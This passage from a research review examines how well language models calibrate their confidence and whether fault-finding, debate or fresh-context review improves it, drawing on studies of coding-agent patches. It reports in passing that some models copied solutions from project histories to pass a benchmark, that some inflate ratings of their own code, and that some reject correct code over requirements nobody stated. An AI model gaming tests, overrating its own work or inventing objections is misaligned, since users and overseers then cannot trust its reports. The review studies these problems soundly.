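A model's stated confidence responds to cues that contain no information about the answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had three models from 2024 answer science questions in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. An instruction to look for mistakes could lower confidence in the same way, by prompting the model to answer like someone who has doubts. Fischhoff and colleagues had the same worry about asking people for contrary reasons.

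### Debating an identical opponent

A debate exposes a model to opposing arguments even if it doesn't look for them. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models from 2024 and early 2025 debate six policy motions. Each side wrote an opening speech before seeing the other's, then a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chances of winning and explained the bet. In debates between different models, the average bet rose from 72.9 to 83.3. In 61.7% of those debates, both sides ended above 75, although their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%.

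A strong model might have good reason to expect to beat a weaker one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was a copy. One side must win, so the two sides' true chances average 50%, even if the motion favours one side. In the debates between different models, AI judges gave the side opposing the motion about 70% of the wins. If that reflects a real advantage, a well-calibrated model would bet 70 when opposing the motion and 30 when defending it, which still averages 50.

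The table gives average bets in the debates between copies, with 120 bets behind each figure.

| Extra instruction or change | Opening bet | Closing bet | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Both sides see the bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| "Your chance is exactly 50%" | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| "Your opponent is highly skilled" | 63.9 | 70.6 | 6.7 |
| Consider the debate from another perspective | 71.0 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
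| Consider why you will win and why your opponent could | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.1 |

The last instruction is the closest to "consider the opposite", and it cut the usual 10- to 11-point rise in confidence to about 3 points. The opening bet was three points higher than in the plain version, a difference small enough to be chance. Prasad and Nguyen call the result a marked improvement, which is fair for the rise, but the closing bet improved by only five points, from 25 points too high to 20.

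The effect also varied widely between models. With the instruction, the rise fell from 12.9 points to 1.3 for GPT-4o mini and from 17.1 to 2.9 for Google's Gemma 3, but only from 9.2 to 7.9 for OpenAI's o3-mini. For DeepSeek's chat model, the rise was slightly larger with the instruction, at 7.5 points instead of 7.1. These figures are rough, with only twelve bets per model, but they give little reason to expect the same benefit from every model.

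Telling the models their exact chance of winning worked better than asking them to think about the opponent, but their average bet still rose gradually to 57.1. That instruction also gives them the correct answer, so nobody could use it on a question whose answer is unknown.

In the plain version, each model's confidence had risen by the closing round, even though it had read two speeches attacking its case. Reading criticism therefore doesn't automatically lower a model's stated confidence. The model's own speech, which comes last before each bet, may have more influence than the criticism. If so, models resemble Koriat and colleagues' students, who also relied on the reasons in their own favour.

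The bets are an imperfect measure of the debaters' confidence, because each debater stood to win its opponent's stake or lose its own. With payoffs like that, the most profitable bet is everything or nothing, even for a debater that puts its chance of winning at 55%. One model reasoned that it should bet the maximum because its copy would bet high. Prasad and Nguyen had another model compare each bet with the private reasoning behind it. That model judged 11.6% of the bets in the plain debates between copies to be higher than the reasoning justified and 2.3% to be lower, so strategic betting probably accounts for only part of the excess.

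The study can't show whether the instruction lowered confidence more for the side that deserved to lose. The AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate, so Prasad and Nguyen had no reliable record of which side had won.

### Judging before answering

If writing an answer biases a model towards it, an obvious remedy is to ask for its confidence first. Xu and colleagues did this with Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They showed each model ten multiple-choice questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly. They asked for the answers in a separate request. The questions ranged from high-school science to GPQA, a set written by people who had doctorates or were working towards them.

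They compared this with several ways of asking for confidence along with the answer. One, the top-k prompt, asks for several best guesses and a probability for each, so the model has to list alternatives alongside its top answer. The table gives expected calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level. The averages come from the results for each subject because the paper's summary column appears to swap Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

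| Method | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | 17.9 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Answer ten questions, then estimate the number right | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| Estimate the number right without answering | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of separation because in both, models were asked about ten questions at once. Leaving out the answers reduced the error for every model, by 25 points for Claude and about five for GPT-4o.

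Part of this gain came from lower confidence on everything. On college biology, Llama and Claude got about 90% right, but their calibration error rose from 1.4 and 4.2 points when they gave answer and confidence together to 17.1 when they judged first. The method that fixed their overconfidence on the hardest questions seems to have made them underconfident on easy ones. GPT-4o's confidence followed difficulty more closely. Its error stayed at about four points on college biology and fell from 48.5 to 16.1 on expert chemistry. The study doesn't show whether GPT-4o got better at identifying which of ten chemistry answers were wrong, because a single estimate for the whole batch can't reveal that.

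Listing rival answers improved calibration considerably for Llama and Claude but hardly at all for GPT-4o. It also lowered average accuracy across the nine subjects by about four points for Claude, three for GPT-4o and one for Llama. Some of the better calibration therefore came with worse answers, the reverse of what Koriat and colleagues saw when people wrote down every reason they could find.

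### Several estimates at once

People gain from averaging two guesses, and a model can write five as easily as two. The formula for two guesses extends to n of them, with σ² again the average squared error of a single estimate and ρ the correlation between any two:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Averaging five estimates cuts the squared error by 48% compared with a single estimate if the correlation between their errors is 0.4, but by only 8% if it is 0.9. When a model writes all five in one reply, the earlier estimates can influence the later ones, so they are likely to be highly correlated. Averaging also can't remove any bias they share.

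In an example from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a model read about Tomasz, a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and estimated the chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one figure. When asked for five figures with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. The extra figures fell on either side of the original 2% and barely changed the estimate.

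Jhang's paper is a single-author preprint with small problem sets, but he preregistered the relevant experiment. It tested four models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B and Spark X2.6. Some problems required them to combine a base rate with the strength of a piece of evidence. Others gave the success rates of two groups, or the same facts as failure rates, and asked for the combined success rate. Each problem has a known correct answer, and the table gives the models' errors in percentage points. The framing gap is the difference between a model's answers to the two versions of the same problem.

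| What the model had to give | Error on base-rate problems | Error on framing problems | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One estimate after working through the arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights as well as estimates raised the three errors by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. These increases are relative to asking for several estimates without weights, so they don't show that several estimates are worse than one. Compared with a single estimate, weighted estimates had an error 5.46 points higher on the base-rate problems and 5.76 points lower on the framing problems. Gemma's error on the framing problems fell by 31.5 points, and without Gemma the average error on those problems would have risen by 2.8 points.

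Jhang also tested whether the weighting itself caused the larger errors. When he took the replies that included weights and averaged their estimates equally instead, the errors changed by less than 0.1 points. Asking for weights must therefore have led the models to write worse estimates. Any prompt that makes a model reflect in a set format could have a similar problem, since the format alone can change the judgment.

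Working through the arithmetic beat every other method. It makes the model carry out steps that a quick answer skips, whereas producing more estimates can just add more guesses. To help in the same way, objections would have to make the model do work it would otherwise skip.

Jhang got a smaller benefit from making rival answers compete. On questions with three possible outcomes, he let each model rate the outcomes freely, then rescaled the ratings to add up to 100%. This gave an error 1.3 points lower than requiring the model to make the ratings add up itself. Rating each outcome in a separate request lowered the error by 1.7 points. Neither method reliably led the models to pick the right outcome more often.

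### Anchors and loaded questions

Mussweiler and Strack reduced anchoring in car experts by asking them for arguments against the suggested price. Attempts to reduce it in models have mostly used less targeted instructions. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions that included an "expert" opinion. They tried asking the models to reason step by step, work from principles, ignore the opinion, and reflect, but none of these effectively reduced the opinion's influence.

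This resembles the failure of warnings and appeals to effort in people, but it doesn't show whether a targeted request would work. Telling a model to ignore a number leaves the number in its context and adds nothing to counter it. Asking why the number is too high would at least add some reasons against it. Lou and Sun recommend giving a model hints from several directions so that it doesn't fix on one, which is close to writing the opposite case for it.

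Jhang tested whether asking a model for several weighted estimates reduces the influence of a number that the prompt describes as random. His index is 0 when the number has no effect and 1 when the estimate moves in full proportion to it. Asking for five estimates cut the index from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, a small model. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from OpenAI that had almost no bias to begin with, it raised the index from 0.04 to 0.20.

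A user's question can also contain the bias. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines confirmation bias in a model as a tendency to amplify what the prompt presupposes, even when the presupposition is false. One of its examples, "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", invites a list of harms, though the seeds just pass through the digestive system. The paper also gives a version that correctly presupposes the seeds are harmless.

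Any test of "consider the opposite" should include a version of the question with a false premise and a version with a true one. An instruction to challenge the premise would improve the answer to the first and could damage the answer to the second. If researchers tested only false premises, a model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect score.

The number of objections may matter too, but probably not for the reason that the ease-of-retrieval theory gives for people. A model can write a twelfth objection as easily as the first, so it has no obvious difficulty to interpret. But the objections might still get weaker towards the end of the list, as they did for Jørgensen's software developers, and the model would then give its confidence figure right after the weakest ones. There is little direct evidence on this. Jhang suggests that three estimates might be a good number to ask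 for, but only as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Giving up right answers

Objections can change a model's answer too little, but they can also make it abandon a correct one. Prasad and Nguyen cite 2023 research by Xu and colleagues in which models gave up correct beliefs in response to persuasive arguments. Laban and colleagues tested a milder challenge the same year, asking ten models a question and then something like "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

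Whether a challenge helps depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let a be the share of right answers before the challenge, f the share of wrong answers that it fixes, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × f − a × d.

A model that is right 80% of the time has four right answers for every wrong one, so challenging every answer improves accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. This threshold rises with the model's accuracy, reaching nineteen times for a model that is right 95% of the time.

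In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer school mathematics problems, look for faults in its answers and then improve them. It initially got 76% right. After two rounds, it had corrected nearly a third of its wrong answers (about 8% of the total) but spoiled about an eighth of its right ones (about 9% of the total), so its accuracy fell slightly. On common-sense questions, where the wrong options are plausible, accuracy fell from 76% to 38% after one round.

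Asking a model to find problems with its answer implies that there are some, much as a premortem asks people to assume that a plan has failed. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues attributed some of these gains to the researchers' use of the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With the key, the model revises only its wrong answers, so it never changes a right answer to a wrong one (d is zero). The key identifies the wrong answers, which the model's self-assessment is supposed to do.

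The same paper compared a debate among several copies of a model with asking the model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. With nine replies each, the debate solved 83% of the mathematics problems and the vote solved 88%. The replies in a vote can't influence one another, so their errors are less correlated, as the averaging formula requires.

These results seem to contradict the debates between copies, in which models grew more confident when challenged. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found both tendencies in the same experiments, with models including Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. When a model could see its first answer, it became more confident in that answer and less willing to change it. But it also gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice. A model may therefore defend a position while arguing for it but drop it when someone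 else says it is wrong. A prompt that asks for objections could trigger either response, depending on whether the model treats the objections as its own or as criticism from the user.

Excessive doubt also shows up in stated probabilities. In one of Jhang's tests, a model was told that an event had happened and then asked for the probability of that event, which should have been close to 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one moved gpt-oss-120b's answer 10.7 points further from 100% but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer 4.2 points closer.

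### What reasoning models have changed

The models in Huang and colleagues' experiments usually wrote a short solution and stopped. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They often check steps, try other approaches and backtrack, because their training rewards correct answers however they reach them. They may therefore have considered the opposite several times before anyone asks them to.

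The five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested on LifeEval were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models, with an expected calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 compared with 0.48). Both groups guessed ages about equally well, so they differed in how well they judged their guesses. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident, stating 49.8% confidence when its score was 54.0%.

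Michael and colleagues see a parallel with people who reflect on why they may be wrong. But LifeEval is a favourable test for a model that reasons, because the model can calculate its confidence figure. If it has learned roughly how ages at death are distributed, it can work out the chance that a 75-year-old man will die within five years of age 86 without noticing any mistake of its own. Judging whether its own proof or program contains an error is a different skill, and good results on LifeEval don't guarantee it.

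The debates support this caution. Two of the reasoning models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, made opening bets of 70.0 and 70.8 when debating copies of themselves, above the average of 64.1. QwQ's bets then rose by 17.6 points, the most of the ten models. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and being a reasoning model. A model can't calculate how well it has argued, so it has to rely on its own impression.

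Reasoning models seem less susceptible to anchoring. Jhang cites two studies from 2025 that found this, one of eleven models and one of simulated price negotiations. His results also suggest that extra prompting helps reasoning models less. On base-rate problems told as stories, gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, had an average error below half a point whether he asked for one estimate or several. Ordinary models had errors of 10 to 28 points on the same problems.

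Telling a model like that to reconsider helps as little as it helped the lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study. It can also do harm, as it did when gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened.

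## Asking an agent to find faults in finished work

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. After it changes a program, it can reopen the files, follow what the new code does and notice something it missed, whereas a model that reconsiders a quiz answer has only its own network to draw on. Finished code is therefore a promising place to try a fault-finding prompt, an instruction to search for defects in a piece of work before rating it.

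### One hundred coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection built from the histories of real software projects. In each task, an agent changes code to fix a described problem or add a missing feature, and its work is graded by tests it can't see. The tasks are large, with an average change of 107 lines across four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 22%.

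A fresh instance of the same model, with no memory of doing the work, then estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it saw only the task description and the existing code. During the work, it read the agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it read the finished change, called a patch, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. Kaddour and colleagues ran this last review twice, once with a plain request and once with a prompt telling the rater that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and to report them before giving its estimate.

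The experiment tests only careful reading. The raters could read and search the code but not change it, so that they couldn't see test results. In ordinary use, a coding agent can usually also run the program, which is the surest way to learn something new about it.

| Model (actual success) | When the rater gave its estimate | Average estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
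| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After, plain review | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, fault-finding review | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After, plain review | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, fault-finding review | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
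| | After, plain review | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, fault-finding review | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Plain reviews overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. The fault-finding prompt reduced this by 12 to 15 points and gave the lowest calibration error for every model. A team that accepted every patch with an estimated success rate of 70% or higher would accept 72% of the failed patches with plain reviews and 45% with the prompt.

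One task shows the prompt working as intended. Open Library, an online book catalogue, needed its search results to include an identifier for books in a particular collection. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields the search fetches. The plain reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer read further and found that the function assembling the response left the field out, so users would never see it. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

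In another task, an agent had to fix an error in a login service. The estimated chance of success was 72% before the work, 78% during it and 92% in the plain review. The fault-finding reviewer found some problems but concluded that "minor concerns don't affect the main use case" and gave 85%. That patch also failed. Searching for faults lowered the estimate by seven points, too little to change anyone's decision.

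### How many of the failures were real

These comparisons depend on the tests being correct, and many are not. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Investigator agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) broken. Experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) broken. Some tests require details that the description never mentions, and some descriptions omit requirements or mislead the agent. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

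Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether their 100 tasks came from the public set. If 30 of them were broken and the agent failed the tests on all 30, the most generous assumption is that all 30 patches were correct. A more moderate one is that the agent would have done as well on the broken tasks as on the others, which amounts to leaving the broken ones out.

| Model | Plain review | Fault-finding review | Recorded success | Success with broken tasks left out | Success if every broken task hid a correct patch |
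|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 61% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 62% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 47% | 27% | 39% | 57% |

Even in the most generous case, the plain reviews were too high, by 8 points for GPT, 25 for Gemini and 4 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, the gaps for GPT and Claude in that case could be due to chance. If the broken tasks are left out, and assuming the raters were as confident on the rest, the gaps are 23 points for GPT, 46 for Gemini and 22 for Claude.

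The value of the fault-finding prompt also depends on which column is closest to the truth. If GPT's real success rate was 50%, the prompt reduced its overestimate from 23 points to 11. If Claude's was 57%, the prompt turned a nearly accurate estimate into one that was 10 points too low.

The most generous case is unlikely. OpenAI found that 4.1% to 9.4% of the public tasks have tests so lax that incomplete work can pass, so some of the recorded successes were probably failures. Agents can also pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although only roughly 70% of the tasks are sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is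 even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. If 24% are unsolvable, GPT's success rate could be at most 59%.

Wrong labels affect discrimination as well. If a share w of the recorded failures are really correct patches, and raters treat them like other correct patches, the measured AUROC is

measured AUROC = (1 − w) × true AUROC + w × 0.5.

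In the most generous case, 30 of GPT's 65 failures were correct patches, and the plain reviewer's measured AUROC of 0.58 would correspond to a true AUROC of about 0.65. The fault-finding reviewer's 0.64 for Claude would correspond to about 0.74. Broken tests may therefore hide some of the reviewers' skill, but even with these higher AUROCs, the reviewers would be far from reliable at detecting bad patches.

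### Finding faults or lowering the number

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the fault-finding prompt lowered estimates equally for all patches or more for faulty ones. For each patch, they subtracted the estimate given under that prompt from the estimate given under the plain prompt. They then compared the average drop for patches that passed the tests with the average drop for patches that failed.

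| Model | Fall on passing patches | Fall on failing patches | p-value of the difference | AUROC, plain → fault-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt acted only as a hint to give a lower number. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failing work and AUROC rose, as we would expect if the search found real faults. Kaddour and colleagues say that the prompt gave these two models "genuinely better signal", but neither difference is statistically significant. Claude's AUROC had heavily overlapping confidence intervals of 0.42 to 0.67 in the plain review and 0.51 to 0.76 with the prompt.

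Combining the three p-values with the formula used for Jørgensen's experiments gives a two-sided p of about 0.05 for a larger fall on failing work across all three models. This is some evidence of an informative shift, but the formula assumes independent p-values, and all three models attempted the same 100 tasks. Broken tests would also tend to hide such a shift, because they count some correct patches as failures. Under the assumptions most favorable to the agents, the fall on patches that were actually wrong would be about 26 points for Gemini, 22 for Claude, and only 13 for GPT. Mislabeled patches therefore can't explain why GPT's shift looks uniform.

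It is also unclear whether the wording of the prompt caused the improvement. Fault-finding reviewers took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per patch on average, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for plain reviewers, so they may have done better on some patches simply because they read more code. A plain review with an instruction to take 23 steps would have separated the two explanations. The distinction matters less to a user, since an extra 29 cents is a small price for catching a bad patch, but it isn't worth paying for a prompt that only lowers GPT's numbers.

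Passing patches lost between 5 and 11 points, and other research suggests why a correct patch might lose points. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for rejecting correct code. The models add requirements that nobody stated, assume stricter input types, object to speed or style, or report boundary errors that don't exist. A reviewer whose only job is to find problems can nearly always raise one of these objections.

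Kaddour and colleagues also argue that the fault-finding prompt breaks a false consensus among the three models. They counted an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Before the work, the models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were right. With the fault-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. But most attempts failed, so anything that pushed estimates below 50%, such as lowering them all by the same amount, would have made the predictions right more often.

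### Correcting the numbers without a review

If a prompt only lowers every estimate, simple statistics can do the same job for less. Recalibration compares a model's past estimates with the outcomes and converts each new estimate accordingly. Platt scaling, the version that Kaddour and colleagues used, fits two numbers, a and b, in

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))),

where s is the original estimate and p the corrected one. Applied to GPT's plain reviews, it cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The fault-finding prompt got only to 0.30.

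An error as low as 0.01 is unlikely on new tasks. Even if GPT's true success rate were 35%, the share of successes in 100 new tasks would typically differ from it by four or five percentage points. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted and scored the curve on the same tasks, but the low error suggests that they did. Still, recalibration would beat the prompt even if the error on new tasks were ten times larger.

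Recalibration keeps the estimates in the same order as long as a is positive, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58. The calibration error doesn't reflect this limit. Because the estimates barely separate working patches from failing ones, they have to cluster around 35% after correction, and a programmer learns almost nothing from them about which patches to check. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports this pattern on two collections of Python problems, where recalibration greatly improved the Brier score but the corrected estimates predicted success hardly better than the average pass rate did.

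The measure in that comparison is the Brier skill score,

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of always stating the success rate).

Someone who gives the overall success rate as the estimate for every job has a skill score of 0. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, saying 35% for every GPT patch would give a Brier score of 0.23, which is better than the 0.31 for the fault-finding reviews. Those reviews have skill scores of −0.36 for GPT, −0.32 for Claude and −1.97 for Gemini, so all three models would have predicted better by giving their own success rate for every patch.

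But they would have needed to know that record, and it changes quickly, since the best agents now pass 80% of the public tasks. A reviewer that spots real faults doesn't need such a record, because a missing field in the output is a fault whatever the average success rate. So if the gains for Gemini and Claude are real, some discrimination is more useful than the calibration table suggests.

### Estimates before and during the work

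Raters who saw only the task had a higher AUROC than plain reviewers who saw the finished patch, for all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, who stops thinking about how hard the task was. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the rater gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, not knowing the exact name of an option in the underlying Chromium code. The reviewer who saw the patch thought its logic was sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

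The differences in AUROC are well within chance, and the estimates made before the work were just as overconfident, with Gemini's averaging 99%. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work improved calibration for GPT and Claude but left AUROC about the same as in the plain review, at 0.57 and 0.54. Taking the higher one made overconfidence worse but gave these models their best AUROC, 0.68 and 0.65. Kaddour and colleagues write that the more cautious of two conflicting estimates is usually correct, but that would be true of almost any pair of estimates when at least two-thirds of attempts fail.

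In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used a larger set of 1,140 short Python tasks and asked models to estimate their chance of success on each task before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, although the instructions warned that a failure would be a very serious mistake. Most models were still better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at this ranking, except within the Claude family.

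In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and half the contracts were beyond the model's ability. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that judged perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made money, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting them and earned about nothing.

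Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, so experience hadn't made it better at telling which tasks it could do. It profited because it already had some idea and began to act on it by accepting fewer contracts. Suppose a model accepts 70% of the contracts it can fulfil and 40% of those it can't. It earns 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.40, or 15 cents per contract, even though it ranks tasks no better than when it accepted everything. Greater caution overall can improve a model's decisions if it had been accepting too many contracts and its ranking contains some information.

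The evidence on estimates made during the work is conflicting. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, raters read an agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and their confidence fell steadily. GPT's average went from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67% and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which is 10 points below Claude's success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet" and consider it uninformative, because confidence fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on successes and 38 on failures, and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Their description omits an exception, Gemini, whose AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

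Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older collection in which OpenAI has also found serious flaws. Each model estimated its own chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, which raised their AUROC at first. But their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they would fail too, and by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start.

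The findings probably conflict partly because of who gave the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues had an outside rater read an unfinished job and look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues' agents rated a job they were in the middle of. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't establish this explanation. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, reasoning models did no better than others, although the researchers had expected them to correct course.

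Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, extends the evidence beyond coding to simulated shopping, household chores and websites. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. The product of the confidence the agent reported at each step predicted failure on the household chores with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, but it mostly measured how long a run lasted, because it shrinks with every extra step. When Matsnev replaced the reported figures with random numbers, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94, and a score based only on the number of steps reached 0.96 to 0.99.

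Asking for more self-assessment may also distract an agent from its task. Across Matsnev's five models and five benchmarks, the success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence report to 27.0% with the most elaborate one. With about 2,500 runs for each method, a difference this small could easily be due to chance, though Matsnev attributes it to the longer prompt.

### Rating one's own work in the same conversation

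A fault-finding prompt might work best in a fresh conversation if outsiders doubt the agent's work more than the agent does. Kaddour and colleagues tested the related possibility that models favour patches from their own family. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each rated both models' patches.

| Rater | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
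| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

In Kaddour and colleagues' test, GPT and Gemini both preferred GPT's patches, by 23 and 19 points respectively. The paper describes this as GPT favouring its own work and Gemini doing the reverse, but a shared preference for GPT's patches is a simpler reading. That preference was at least partly justified, because GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks (35% against 22%). Neither rater could tell good patches from bad within a set, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.57. The test did not include Claude.

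Where the work appears in the conversation seems to matter more than who wrote it. A model treats text in its own replies as something it has said. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench tasks in a single step and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. When a patch appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation, the ratings separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a follow-up to its own reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

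GPT-5 rated its own incorrect code more generously than a different model did, while ratings of correct code differed less. Moving a review to a fresh conversation therefore lowers confidence mainly in incorrect code. The evidence that the fault-finding prompt does this is weaker. Telling a model outright that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias toward its own code.

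The 0.99 is hard to reconcile with the 0.51 to 0.58 that fresh reviewers scored in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. Khullar and colleagues gave the model the relevant files and asked for a patch in one step, whereas SWE-bench Pro tasks take many steps across several files. Bad patches to the simpler tasks may have been easy to recognise. All of Kaddour and colleagues' figures show that plenty of overconfidence remains on harder work, even in a fresh conversation.

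Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same kind of bias in six open models answering multiple-choice questions. The models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, depending on the measure of confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's also improved calibration. But the researchers asked about all four options in turn, and three are always wrong, so a well-calibrated model would average 25% confidence and anything that lowered confidence would have helped in that test.

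Evidence that a fresh start helps a model find specific errors is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported faults that matched a planted error. Reviews in a fresh conversation scored 28.6% and reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for fresh reviews, but that advantage disappeared when Song excluded a run with unverifiable records and analyzed the remaining runs together.

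A second look in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a further experiment by Song in which another round of review raised the number of false alarms by 62%. Fresh reviewers weren't precise either, reporting an average of 4.5 faults per item, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Every item contained errors, so the study can't show how many faults the reviewers would have reported in clean work, which a user needs to know before trusting a list of complaints.

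### Premortem prompts for agents

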